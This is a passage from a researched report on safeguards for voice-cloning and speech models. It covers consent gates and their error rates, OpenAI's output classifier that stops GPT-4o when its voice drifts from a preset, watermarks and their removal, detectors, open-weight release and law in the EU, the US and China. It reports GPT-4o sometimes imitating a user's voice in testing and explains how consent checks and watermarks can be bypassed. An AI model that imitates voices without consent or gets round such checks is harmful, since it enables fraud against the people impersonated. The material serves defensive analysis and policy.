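Hugging Face concedes that someone could get past the consent gate by producing the required sentence with another synthesiser. Every free cloning model therefore makes hosted consent checks a little less reliable. Speaker verification does not solve this problem, because it distinguishes one person from another and a good clone sounds like the right person. A service therefore also needs a way to detect artificial speech.

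### Two kinds of error

Few companies publish how often their checks fail, but PatientDesk does. At a similarity threshold of 0.45, it reports refusing 0.5% of genuine readings and accepting 0.45% of readings by the wrong person. The acceptance rate corresponds to about 11 of the 2,460 pairs of recordings by different speakers. The refusal rate cannot be a simple count, because there were only 84 pairs by the same speaker and one refusal would be 1.2%. It may come from a curve fitted to the scores. Even with no refusals in 84 independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%. The test also involved only 13 people and compared ordinary recordings of different speakers, so it does not measure how the check performs against someone trying to defeat it.

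To illustrate such rates with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 honest users and 10,000 fraudsters each try to clone one voice on a large service. If 1% of the fraudulent attempts pass, the service makes 100 fraudulent clones. If it refuses 3% of the honest users, it turns away 3,000 people. The service can change both numbers by moving the similarity threshold.

| Threshold (all numbers invented) | Fraudulent attempts that pass | Fraudulent clones | Honest users refused | People turned away |
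|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3% | 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Medium | 1% | 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| Strict | 0.3% | 30 | 8% | 8,000 |

Moving from lenient to medium prevents 200 fraudulent clones and turns away 2,000 more honest people, or 10 for each clone prevented. Moving from medium to strict prevents another 70 and turns away 5,000 more honest people, or about 71 for each clone prevented. The best setting depends on how much harm a clone does and what happens to the people the service refuses.

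If errors were random, only 3% of the 3,000 genuine users rejected at the medium setting, or 90 people, would fail a second attempt. But fraudsters can also retry. With three independent attempts each, their chance of passing at least once rises from 1% to $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%, so a service that allows unlimited attempts loses much of its protection.

Consent checks tend to wrongly reject the same people each time. A recogniser that struggles with an accent will struggle again on the second attempt, and somebody with aphasia may never read the consent sentence accurately enough. A human reviewer could accept old recordings and a doctor's letter instead, which is slow but affordable if only a few hundred people need it. Without this alternative, a service that tightens its threshold will turn away patients before it stops the most capable fraudsters.

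### GPT-4o's controls and their successors

Consent checks restrict which voices may enter a system, but a model that both hears and speaks also needs controls on its output. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report from August 2024, describes an early attempt at such controls. GPT-4o could take in and produce speech, so it could potentially copy a voice it heard and identify the speaker. In rare cases during testing, it unexpectedly answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

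OpenAI created preset voices with actors and trained GPT-4o to use only those. A separate classifier monitored the speech as it was generated and stopped it if the voice no longer matched the chosen preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. That percentage depends on how common deviations were in the test. Deviations were rare in ordinary conversations, so a larger share of the alarms there would have cut off customers when the voice was correct.

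OpenAI also measured how reliably GPT-4o refused to identify speakers. The model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, up from 83% for an earlier version. It complied with 83% of the requests it should have answered, such as those to attribute a famous quotation, which can be done from the words alone.

OpenAI's current voice model, GPT-Live-1, accepts custom voices as well as presets. The customer chooses a voice at the start of a session and cannot change it during the session, so any output monitor has only one voice to compare with the speech. OpenAI has moved from a short list of permitted voices to a set that can grow as people consent to the use of their voices, much as Google has with Gemini.

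### Watermarks

An audio watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to a recording. People do not hear it, but a detector that knows the pattern can find it. In a simple version, the sound consists of $n$ samples $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and the pattern is a secret sequence $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ in which every entry is +1 or −1. The service adds a small multiple $\alpha$ of the pattern to the sound. The detector multiplies the marked sound by the pattern, entry by entry, and takes the average:

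$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i + \alpha w_i)\,w_i = \alpha + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i w_i$$

The mark contributes exactly $\alpha$, because each $w_i$ multiplied by itself is 1. The other term is the chance agreement between the speech and the pattern. If $\sigma$ is the typical size of a sample and the samples are independent, this term is usually about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The mark therefore exceeds chance by a factor of $\alpha\sqrt{n}/\sigma$.

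If the watermark is 1% as strong as the speech, one second of audio, with 24,000 samples, gives a factor of about 1.5, which could easily occur by chance. Ten seconds give 4.9, which almost never occurs by chance. This example is simplified, since neighbouring samples in real speech resemble each other, but it shows why a watermark is harder to detect in a short cry for help than in a long speech. Compression or noise can weaken the watermark further.

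Newer designs replace the fixed pattern with neural networks. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) trains one network to add the mark and another to detect it, and distorts the audio in between so that the detector learns to find the mark in altered recordings. The detector can locate the artificial parts of a recording. The mark can carry 16 bits, enough to distinguish 65,536 sources, such as different versions of a model.

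A detector is more useful if many companies use the same watermark. Google adds its SynthID watermark to every clip from its Gemini audio models. Sood (2026), in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*, reported in June that ElevenLabs had started using it too. Google's replicated voices also carry C2PA credentials, a signed record of a file's origin. This record is attached to the file rather than hidden in the sound, so it is easily lost when somebody converts or re-uploads the file, and an ordinary telephone call does not transmit it.

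Audio watermarks are not yet very robust. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* (2025), Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine schemes against 22 types of distortion, and none withstood all of them. Some may still survive the processing most recordings go through, which matters because not every fraudster will try to remove a watermark.

Even a perfect watermark would do little for a grandparent on the telephone, who has no detector. It would be more useful after the call. If an impostor leaves a voicemail, as in the Rubio case, investigators could look for a mark that identifies the company whose model produced it. If they found no mark, they still couldn't tell whether the voice was real or came from a model that doesn't add one. Some laws now require developers to mark artificial audio, but criminals can still use models that don't comply.

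### Detecting speech without a mark

Other detectors look for traces of artificial speech itself. They learn from large collections of real and artificial recordings, and may detect an unnatural transition between sounds or a frequency pattern that one kind of synthesiser leaves behind. They can therefore do badly on new generators even when they do well on familiar ones.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested open detectors on fakes that people had encountered online in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine clip. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. For audio, AUC was 48% lower than on older tests, so even a detector that was perfect on those tests would have fallen to about 0.52. Commercial detectors and those retrained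 on the new material did better, but still worse than human forensic analysts.

Those results are nearly two years old, and both detectors and synthesisers have changed since. A fixed set of test clips still cannot include synthesisers released after it was compiled. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) describes a broader way to test a detector against a cloning system. The tester varies the reference recording, text and settings to estimate how robust the detector is across the whole range. This is more informative than a single accuracy score, but the tester still has to choose which cloning systems to include.

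Detection is more useful when it leads to a service that can trace the customer. After the fake Biden robocall in January 2024, the security company Pindrop analysed the recording and concluded that it probably came from ElevenLabs. Bloomberg then reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. Voters had already received the calls by then, so hosting the model helped with accountability more than prevention. ElevenLabs has also partnered with the detection company Reality Defender, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*.

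Platforms can look for copies of particular people instead of artificial speech in general. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, reports that YouTube has added voice matching to its search for deepfakes of its creators. Voice matching is meant to make the search more accurate, but it cannot tell a clone from a genuine recording by itself, so somebody still has to decide whether a matching video is fake. It also requires YouTube to hold a voice profile for each participant.

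### Which safeguards survive an open release

Most of the measures above depend on a server that the developer controls.

| Measure | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Consent check | Works only if the user chooses to run it |
| Account records, limits and suspensions | Lost |
| Separate output classifier | Works only if the user keeps it |
| Training to refuse or to use preset voices | Remains at first, but further training can weaken it |
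| Watermark added after generation | Remains while the user keeps that step |
| Watermark learned by the model | More durable, but further training can weaken it |
| Detection by a bank or platform | Still possible |

Default settings still matter. *BanglaBox* (2026) describes a Bangla voice-cloning model that researchers built on an existing open one. The new model inherited Resemble AI's watermarking tool, Perth, from the original. Honest developers who build on an open model may well keep a watermark that has no downside for them, and their users may produce marked speech without knowing it, but a fraudster has no such reason to keep it.

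A developer can make the watermark harder to discard by training the model to produce it. In *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2024), San Roman and colleagues watermarked the training data, so that the model's output carried the mark without a separate step. Their detector still recognised the output with more than 75% accuracy after the model was trained further, at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. They worked with music, and the results may differ for speech.

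With a design like Kyutai's first synthesiser, a developer can also keep the consent check on its server while publishing the rest of the model. The developer would control only the creation of new voices. It could not see what people generated afterwards, or take back an embedding it had sent out if the speaker changed their mind.

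## Where the law draws the line

Developers adopt most of these safeguards by choice. Legislators and regulators in the European Union, the United States and China now require some of them, but hardly any law treats speech recognition or speech synthesis as its own category. Some rules apply to a trained model, however people use it. Others apply to a tool (a finished program or service built around a model), to an output such as a fake recording, or to a use such as identifying people in a crowd.

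| Attaches to | Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | EU general-purpose model rules | Large models that can do many tasks | In force |
| Tool | EU marking duty | Systems that generate synthetic audio | In force |
| Tool and use | EU ban on intimate deepfakes | Realistic sexual material made without consent, including audio | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Tool and use | China's deep synthesis rules | Services that generate or alter voices and faces | In force |
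| Tool and output | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Unauthorised copies of a voice, and tools made mainly to produce them | In force |
| Tool and output | NO FAKES Act | Much the same, across the United States | A bill |
| Output | EU deepfake labels | Realistic fakes published by professionals | In force |
| Output | China's labelling rules | Synthetic content, including audio | In force |
| Use | EU biometric rules | Some identification and emotion recognition | Bans in force; other duties from December 2027 |
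| Use | US ruling on AI calls | Calls that use an artificial voice | In force |
| Use | US impersonation rule | Posing as a business or government agency | In force; extension proposed |
| Use | Illinois biometric privacy law | Collecting voiceprints and face scans | In force |
| Use | China's face recognition rules | Identifying or verifying people by face | In force |

### Europe's test for general-purpose models

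The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only law in the table with duties that attach to the model itself. These duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, under which a model normally qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and it can generate language (text or speech), images or video.

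A transcription model writes text, so a large enough one would meet this test. But the Commission excludes a model that "can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks (transcribing speech)". It makes the same exception for a model that only turns text into speech. A pure voice-cloning model would therefore be exempt from these duties, as Whisper would, however convincing its clones were.

The Commission excluded speech recognisers and speech synthesisers because they are not general enough. A model that generates language can usually communicate, store knowledge and reason, which makes it useful for many tasks, while a speech recogniser or synthesiser performs only one. The Commission did not find that either was safe, so a developer cannot cite the exclusion as official approval for releasing a recogniser.

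Many speech models would fall below the threshold anyway. Microsoft trained its small VibeVoice synthesiser in nearly 11,000 processor-hours. Assuming each processor performed 400 trillion operations a second, the total would be about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, less than a sixth of the threshold. This excludes the training of the language model that Microsoft started from.

A single model that can recognize speech, generate it and discuss most subjects is much more likely to qualify. Its developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate it and reduce serious dangers. Voice cloning could be one of those dangers, but the amount of training computation triggers the duty.

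According to the European Commission, developers who publish a model's weights under a genuinely free licence can skip most of the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. These duties may help a voice actor find out whether a developer used their recordings, but they don't stop anyone from cloning the actor's voice.

### Marking and labelling synthetic audio

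Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer synthetic audio systems in the EU have had to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, introduced this extension, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

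The marking duty is the European rule that comes closest to dividing systems by modality. It covers a harmless preset voice as well as a clone. It also covers synthetic text, but the law, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. An ordinary transcript is probably exempt.

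An organisation that publishes a deepfake has a separate duty to tell the audience that the content is artificial. The law defines a deepfake as content that resembles an existing person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. A synthetic newsreader who doesn't sound like any real person would therefore usually need a hidden mark but no deepfake label. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines give cloned podcast presenters as an example of a deepfake. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to label anything.

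The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can meet both duties. Signing is voluntary. The code generally calls for marking audio files with both signed metadata and an inaudible watermark. Signatories must also provide a detector, normally free of charge, and make it work with other companies' detectors by 2 February 2027. Because a radio programme cannot display an icon, the code allows spoken disclaimers, as Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

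The Commission and a board of national representatives have since accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and companies that do not sign must still obey the law. PPC Land puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

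According to the law firm PLMJ, the code recommends building the watermark into the model, which makes it harder for users of open weights to leave the mark out. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft went further on open models, suggesting that developers train the mark into the weights. In the music experiments described earlier, such a mark survived some further training.

### Stricter rules for recognition

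Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The law defines biometric data broadly enough to include the sound of a voice. It also bans systems that use such data to guess someone's race, political opinions or sexual orientation, and it limits how police can identify people in public places in real time.

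Another ban covers databases built by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras, which is roughly how Clearview built its search tool. The ban does not cover voices, so a company that scraped podcasts to build a voice search engine would not break it, although Europe's data-protection law might well stop the project.

Other biometric systems are legal but "high-risk", including those that identify people at a distance and the emotion recognisers that the law still allows. Their suppliers' duties will include managing risks, keeping technical records and making human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk list excludes systems that only verify that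 somebody is who they claim to be, such as a bank's voice check or the speaker match in a consent check.

Voice cloning does not appear on the high-risk list either. A call centre that uses software to detect boredom in its workers' voices breaks the AI Act even if every worker knows about it. An advertiser that clones an actor's voice without permission must label the result, but the Act does not forbid the clone, although fraud law, privacy law or the actor's rights over their own voice may. The AI Act therefore regulates some recognition much more strictly than most voice cloning, and a developer who assumed that recognition was safe would misjudge its legal position in Europe.

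The Act imposes almost no duties specific to plain transcription, and it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. This exemption covers the users who can do the most harm with a speech recogniser, such as an intelligence agency that transcribes millions of calls.

European data-protection law gives biometric data special protection when someone processes it to identify a particular person. A speaker embedding, the list of numbers an encoder produces to represent a voice, clearly qualifies when a company uses it to find a caller in a database. If the company uses the same embedding only to make a synthesiser sound like that caller, it is still personal data but may not get the extra protection.

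### The ban on intimate deepfakes

The omnibus also added two bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on those that generate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators were mainly responding to "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures, but the second ban expressly includes audio and realistic depictions of a person's voice, as well as their face or body. A sexual recording in a cloned voice could therefore fall under it.

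A company that offers a cloning system can break the ban without intending anyone to make such recordings. It does so if the system can produce the banned material in a foreseeable and reproducible way, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A synthesiser that reads any text in any voice will usually meet the first condition, so whether the company breaks the ban will usually depend on its safeguards.

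The provider of a hosted service can cite its consent checks and monitoring as safeguards. A downloaded model may come with a text filter, but it is unclear whether deleting the filter would count as a significant modification. A checkbox where users agree not to misuse the model seems weak as a technical safeguard, though nobody yet knows how strictly the authorities will interpret the rule.

Leaving the voice encoder out of a release would strengthen the developer's legal position, because replacing an encoder is a much larger change than deleting a filter. The ban therefore gives developers a legal reason to separate preset voices from cloning, but it covers only sexual material, and there is no equivalent ban for fraud.

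The omnibus does not require anyone to stop research on voice cloning, and its introduction says the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" involved. It also says that what a company can reasonably do about misuse after release depends on how it distributed the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. That is realistic, but it could reward developers for giving up control unless regulators expect stronger precautions before an open release.

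### American rules on calls and impersonation

American federal rules concentrate on what callers and fraudsters do. In February 2024, after the New Hampshire robocall, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under a 1991 law restricting calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". A caller who uses an AI-generated voice therefore generally needs the recipient's prior consent, whether or not the voice imitates a real person.

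Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and courts can triple that if the caller acted wilfully, so ten thousand calls could cost $5 million to $15 million. That is a serious threat to a marketing company with an office and a bank account, but much less of one to a criminal abroad. Judges in these private lawsuits also need not follow the commission's ruling on AI voices, because the Supreme Court decided in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson (2025) that trial courts can interpret the 1991 law for themselves.

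The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids people from posing as a business or a government agency. It applies equally to a cloned voice, a human mimic and a forged letter, so it is hard to evade by changing technology. But it does not cover posing as an individual, such as somebody's grandchild.

In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, though the extension remains a proposal. It also proposed making companies liable for supplying goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, will be used for unlawful impersonation. This provision could apply to developers. A hosted service that ignored repeated complaints about one customer would plainly have reason to know. A developer that publishes weights knows that some stranger will probably misuse them, but not who or when. The FTC would have to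 decide whether such general knowledge is enough. If it is, the rule could also cover makers of telephones and recording software.

### American rights in a voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices, including simulations of them, against unauthorised use. It was the music industry's response to songs in cloned voices, but it protects everyone in the state. It also applies to anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation.

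This provision applies easily to a small model trained to imitate one singer, but less easily to a general cloning model. The general model's developer can point to dubbing, audiobooks and patients who have lost their voices, and argue that unauthorised copying is not its main purpose. The same weights could therefore be lawful on the developer's own page and unlawful in a package called "celebrity voice maker".

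The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a federal right over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. Senators and representatives from both parties reintroduced it in April 2025. It would require online platforms to remove unauthorised copies after a complaint. It would also apply to products that are designed primarily to make unauthorised copies of specific people, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose. A general-purpose synthesiser would probably not meet any of these descriptions. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

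In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Unlike the new European ban, it covers only visual material, so it does not apply to sexual audio in a cloned voice.

The strictest American rule on speech models may be a law about recognition, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a company to get written permission before it collects someone's voiceprint or face scan. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion to settle a case about face recognition.

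These biometric laws may discourage cloning services from matching a speaker to a consent recording. Legislators could fix this by allowing the comparison solely to confirm consent, provided the company promptly deletes the voiceprint.

### China's rules for services

China's deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, regulate companies that offer the public services for generating or altering content with AI, including voices. These companies must verify their users' identities. If a service lets users edit a real person's face or voice, the company must prompt them to inform that person and obtain the person's separate consent. This is weaker than a recorded consent check, because the company does not clearly have to confirm that the person consented.

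Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require both a label people can notice and a hidden one in the file. For audio, the noticeable label can be a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. A customer can ask for a copy without the audible label after accepting responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep a record for at least six months. The exception helps a film studio that will put the notice in the credits, and the record may give investigators a name if the customer lied.

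Preset voices can infringe a person's rights too. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose recordings a software company had turned into a text-to-speech product without her permission. The court treated the synthetic voice as hers because listeners could recognise it, and awarded her 250,000 yuan. The product's users had not supplied a voice sample, so a policy that treated every preset as safe would have missed the infringement.

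China's face recognition rules, in force since June 2025, require companies to have a specific purpose and a real need for using the technology. A company that relies on consent must obtain it separately, and it generally cannot make face recognition the only way to verify a customer. The rules forbid face recognition equipment in hotel rooms, toilets and changing rooms. Organisations that store data on 100,000 faces must register with the authorities. The rules do not apply to research or to training algorithms, and they allow cameras in public places when public security requires them. They therefore restrict shops and landlords far more than the police. They also do not cover the police voice database, because they apply only to faces.

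### Open weights and combined models

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not from its bans or transparency rules, so a developer cannot avoid the marking duty just by giving a synthesiser away. Mistral's non-commercial licence for Voxtral TTS probably would not count as free and open-source anyway, since it restricts what users can do.

Deciding what counts as a system is difficult. According to the Act's introduction, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. A file of weights alone may therefore fall outside the marking duty, while Pocket TTS, which people can install and run with one command, looks much more like a system. A company that builds a reading app on someone else's weights must make sure the app marks its output.

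Volunteers may also fall outside the marking rule. The Act applies to suppliers who make a system available "in the course of a commercial activity", even if they charge nothing. Microsoft would qualify, but the people who keep a community copy of VibeVoice online might not. They can remove the watermark without clearly breaking the rule, and a fraudster is likely to choose their copy.

California has tried to deal with this by regulating the websites that distribute models. Starting in January 2027, a law it passed in October 2025 prohibits sites that offer weights for download from knowingly providing a generative system that doesn't put hidden information about its origin in its output. This could affect Hugging Face much more than an individual developer. It may remove models that don't mark their output from the most convenient place to find them, though people can still share files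 elsewhere.

Rules about outputs and uses apply equally whether the fraudster used open weights, a hosted service or a human impersonator, and they do not restrict honest users. But they take effect only after someone has made the fraudulent call, and the authorities have to find the caller. China's identity checks do not cover people who run downloaded models at home, because they are not offering a service to the public.

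Models that combine speech recognition and voice synthesis are easier to regulate under these laws than they would be under a rule based on modality. Suppose a telephone agent recognises speech, infers the caller's mood and answers in a synthetic voice. In Europe, its supplier must mark the voice as synthetic and, unless it is obvious, make sure callers know they are talking to a machine. The company using it must also tell callers about the emotion recognition. If an employer used the same model to infer its workers' moods, the employer would break the ban, but the developer would not break it merely by supplying a general model that could do this.

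## Comparing the risks and choosing a release rule

A developer can obey all these laws and still not know whether to release a particular model. It has to weigh the harm a release would add against the good it would do, then turn the answer into a rule its staff can also apply to later models. Researchers have mostly worked on measuring the harm, and they disagree about what baseline to measure it against.

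### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method that later work often cites. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and Whisper is one of their examples. The method estimates the marginal risk of open weights, compared with closed models or older technology. A developer with an English voice-cloning model in late 2026 might apply its six steps like this:

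1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. Here, an unskilled fraudster leaves a voicemail in a grandchild's voice, asking for bail money.
2. Describe the existing risk. Human impostors already commit this fraud, and anyone can install a free cloning model with one command.
3. Describe the existing defences. Some families have a safe word or call back on a saved number.
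4. Look for evidence of added risk. The developer compares its model with the best free ones on likeness, languages and ease of use.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against whatever is new. A safe word costs a family nothing, but millions of families would have to agree on one.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The largest is how many fraudsters would simply use another tool.

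Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Ovadya and Whittlestone's *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), the one on voice cloning, described the threat clearly and stated its assumptions, but covered the other four steps only in part. It had little on how well existing defences worked and hardly compared open models with closed ones. This criticism is mild because Ovadya and Whittlestone set out to list options for release, not to measure risk.

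The result depends heavily on which comparison the developer chooses in the fourth step. The developer can compare open weights with a hosted service instead of with existing tools, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted service is safe. In early 2025, four of six voice-cloning services required little more than a ticked box before cloning a voice, so publishing weights would have added less risk than a comparison with a strict service suggests.

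They also admit that the method cannot settle a release decision by itself. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits, it misses dangers that nobody has thought of, and it does not make developers and platforms cooperate. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available.

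### An estimate with invented numbers

For fraud, a developer can put the method into a formula:

$$\text{added harm} = A \times s \times L \times (1 - d)$$

$A$ is the number of attempts people make with the model in a year, $s$ is the share that succeed, $L$ is the average loss, and $d$ is the share of the harm that would happen anyway. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts, 2% succeed and the average victim loses $5,000. That makes 200 victims and $1 million in losses. The release adds $100,000 a year if 90% of this harm would happen anyway, and $800,000 if 20% would.

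The same model could produce either result, depending on when it is released. The larger figure might fit a developer well ahead of the free alternatives, as Meta was with Voicebox in 2023. The smaller figure might fit an average English model in late 2026. If the developer's lead lasted two years, waiting until others caught up would avoid $1.6 million in harm.

The benefit of withholding a voice-cloning model also depends on its language. *TontaubeV1* (2026) describes a downloadable synthesiser that imitates a reference voice in seven European languages, including Dutch, so a Dutch-speaking fraudster already has a substitute for a withheld model. Saygili and colleagues withheld the weights of their Turkish model. If few free models clone Turkish speech well, their decision prevents more harm than withholding a similar English model would.

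Small changes to the inputs can greatly change the estimate. In the American figures for imposter scams, the average loss is about $17,500 and the median is $700. For 200 victims, before any allowance for substitutes, the average gives $3.5 million and the median gives $140,000. The average is the right one to use because the formula estimates a total. The estimate is most sensitive to $d$ when $d$ is high. Raising it from 90% to 95% halves the added harm, and nobody knows the true share that precisely.

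The formula also assumes that fraudsters who switch from another tool succeed no more often with the new one. Suppose the 9,000 attempts that would happen anyway would succeed 1.5% of the time with older tools. Without the release, losses would be 9,000 × 0.015 × $5,000, or $675,000. With it, they are $1 million, so the release adds $325,000 instead of $100,000, and $225,000 of that comes from attempts that would have happened anyway.

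*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which covers language models, recommends estimating the baseline from historical frequencies and having specialists check it. For voice cloning, those frequencies barely exist because official statistics do not separate it from other fraud. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) draws on 569 incidents from public databases and government sources and reports that most involved an unknown tool. Even a perfect count of frauds would therefore not show which release contributed to them.

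The estimate is more useful for finding which number the decision depends on than for producing a total. It also helps avoid misleading percentages. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a model that doubles a fraud with ten victims a year adds ten victims, while one that increases a fraud with 10,000 victims a year by 2% adds 200.

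### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Both attackers, who want to cause harm, and defenders, who want to prevent it, can learn from a published model. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out factors for judging whether defenders gain more than attackers. For both groups, it matters whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. Defenders also need people to work on a solution, and the solution must be effective and possible to spread at a reasonable cost.

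Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use what a developer releases but not to produce it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on the form of the release. Meta's Voicebox paper was useful to people who could train a large model, whereas a cloning program that installs with one command is useful to almost anyone with a laptop. Similarly, a published speech recogniser adds little for an intelligence agency that can build its own, but much more for a jealous partner with hours of secret recordings.

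Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can write a fix and send it to every user within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this holds for voice cloning, and use the 2019 fraud against the British energy company as an example. The fraudsters exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful in ordinary life and hard to change. Software might detect the clone, but someone would have to monitor phone calls, pay for the computation and tolerate false alarms about genuine callers.

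Open cloning models help researchers who train detectors on their output. Demonstrations can also persuade a bank to drop its voice check, although the journalist who got into his own account needed only one clone from a hosted service. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, harm security in a significant share of cases. Their framework deliberately leaves out other benefits, so it doesn't count the value of a recogniser that captions a deaf person's conversation.

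They disagree with Kapoor and colleagues most sharply over substitutes. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and ignore arguments that somebody else will soon publish the same thing or even that similar work is already public. In the invented example, this means counting the full $1 million rather than the $100,000 in a marginal-risk estimate.

When estimating the harm from a release, a developer can reasonably subtract the harm that people would do with models they can already download, because nobody can withdraw those. It should not subtract the harm from models that its rivals might publish next month, because the rivals have yet to decide. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that if companies make this second subtraction, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

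### Harms that the estimate leaves out

The formula suits fraud because fraud has attempts, successes and losses in dollars. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) examined 35 reported incidents involving speech generators between 2019 and 2023, many of which do not fit the formula. The paper classifies harms by how the victim is exposed to the technology. A person can be the subject of a speech generator (for example, when it copies their voice), interact with it, suffer because of it, or be excluded from it. The paper also distinguishes a system's creators from its users, and deliberate harm from harm that results from pursuing some other aim.

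In one "swatting" incident, anonymous callers used synthetic voices to report false bomb threats and send police to schools, hospitals and homes. The officers spoke to the voice and believed it. People in the buildings could be hurt without ever hearing it, and police had less time for everyone else. The callers did not need to imitate anyone, so a preset voice would have been enough. Preset voices are therefore not harmless, although they are less dangerous than clones.

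In five other incidents, companies used recordings of voice actors to build synthetic voices. Some of the actors had signed broad contracts years before the technology existed, one in 2005. The formula does not capture this harm well, because no one made a fraudulent call and the actors' loss is future work they may never be offered. Withholding the weights would not have prevented the harm, because it came from training and selling the models.

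The collection covers only reported incidents, and two of the 35 were demonstrations by journalists who had cloned their own voices. It also leaves out speech recognition, so it can't be used to show that synthesis does more harm. It is most useful for release decisions because Hutiri and colleagues distinguish the harms that developers can measure by testing a model from those they can't. A developer can test how closely a clone resembles a speaker, but can't test the model to find out how much police time people will waste with it.

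Surveillance fits the formula even less well. An agency that transcribes a population's calls makes, in a sense, a single attempt. If that affects a million people, the total harm is $1 million when the developer values the harm to each person at $1, and $1 billion at $1,000. Payment records can't show which value is closer for someone who no longer dares to speak freely on the phone. Nearly all of a rich state's surveillance would also happen anyway, so the added harm comes out close to zero at either value. That estimate may be correct for the state, but not for a small employer.

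People can lose trust in recordings even when nobody has made a clone. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention that people used allegations of faked video to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a government minister in Malaysia. Once convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording, which researchers call the "liar's dividend." Sharma and colleagues heard from members of the public, celebrities and voice actors who had begun to doubt authentic audio. This doubt comes from the existence of cloning, so under the formula, almost none of it counts against any one release, even if the total is large.

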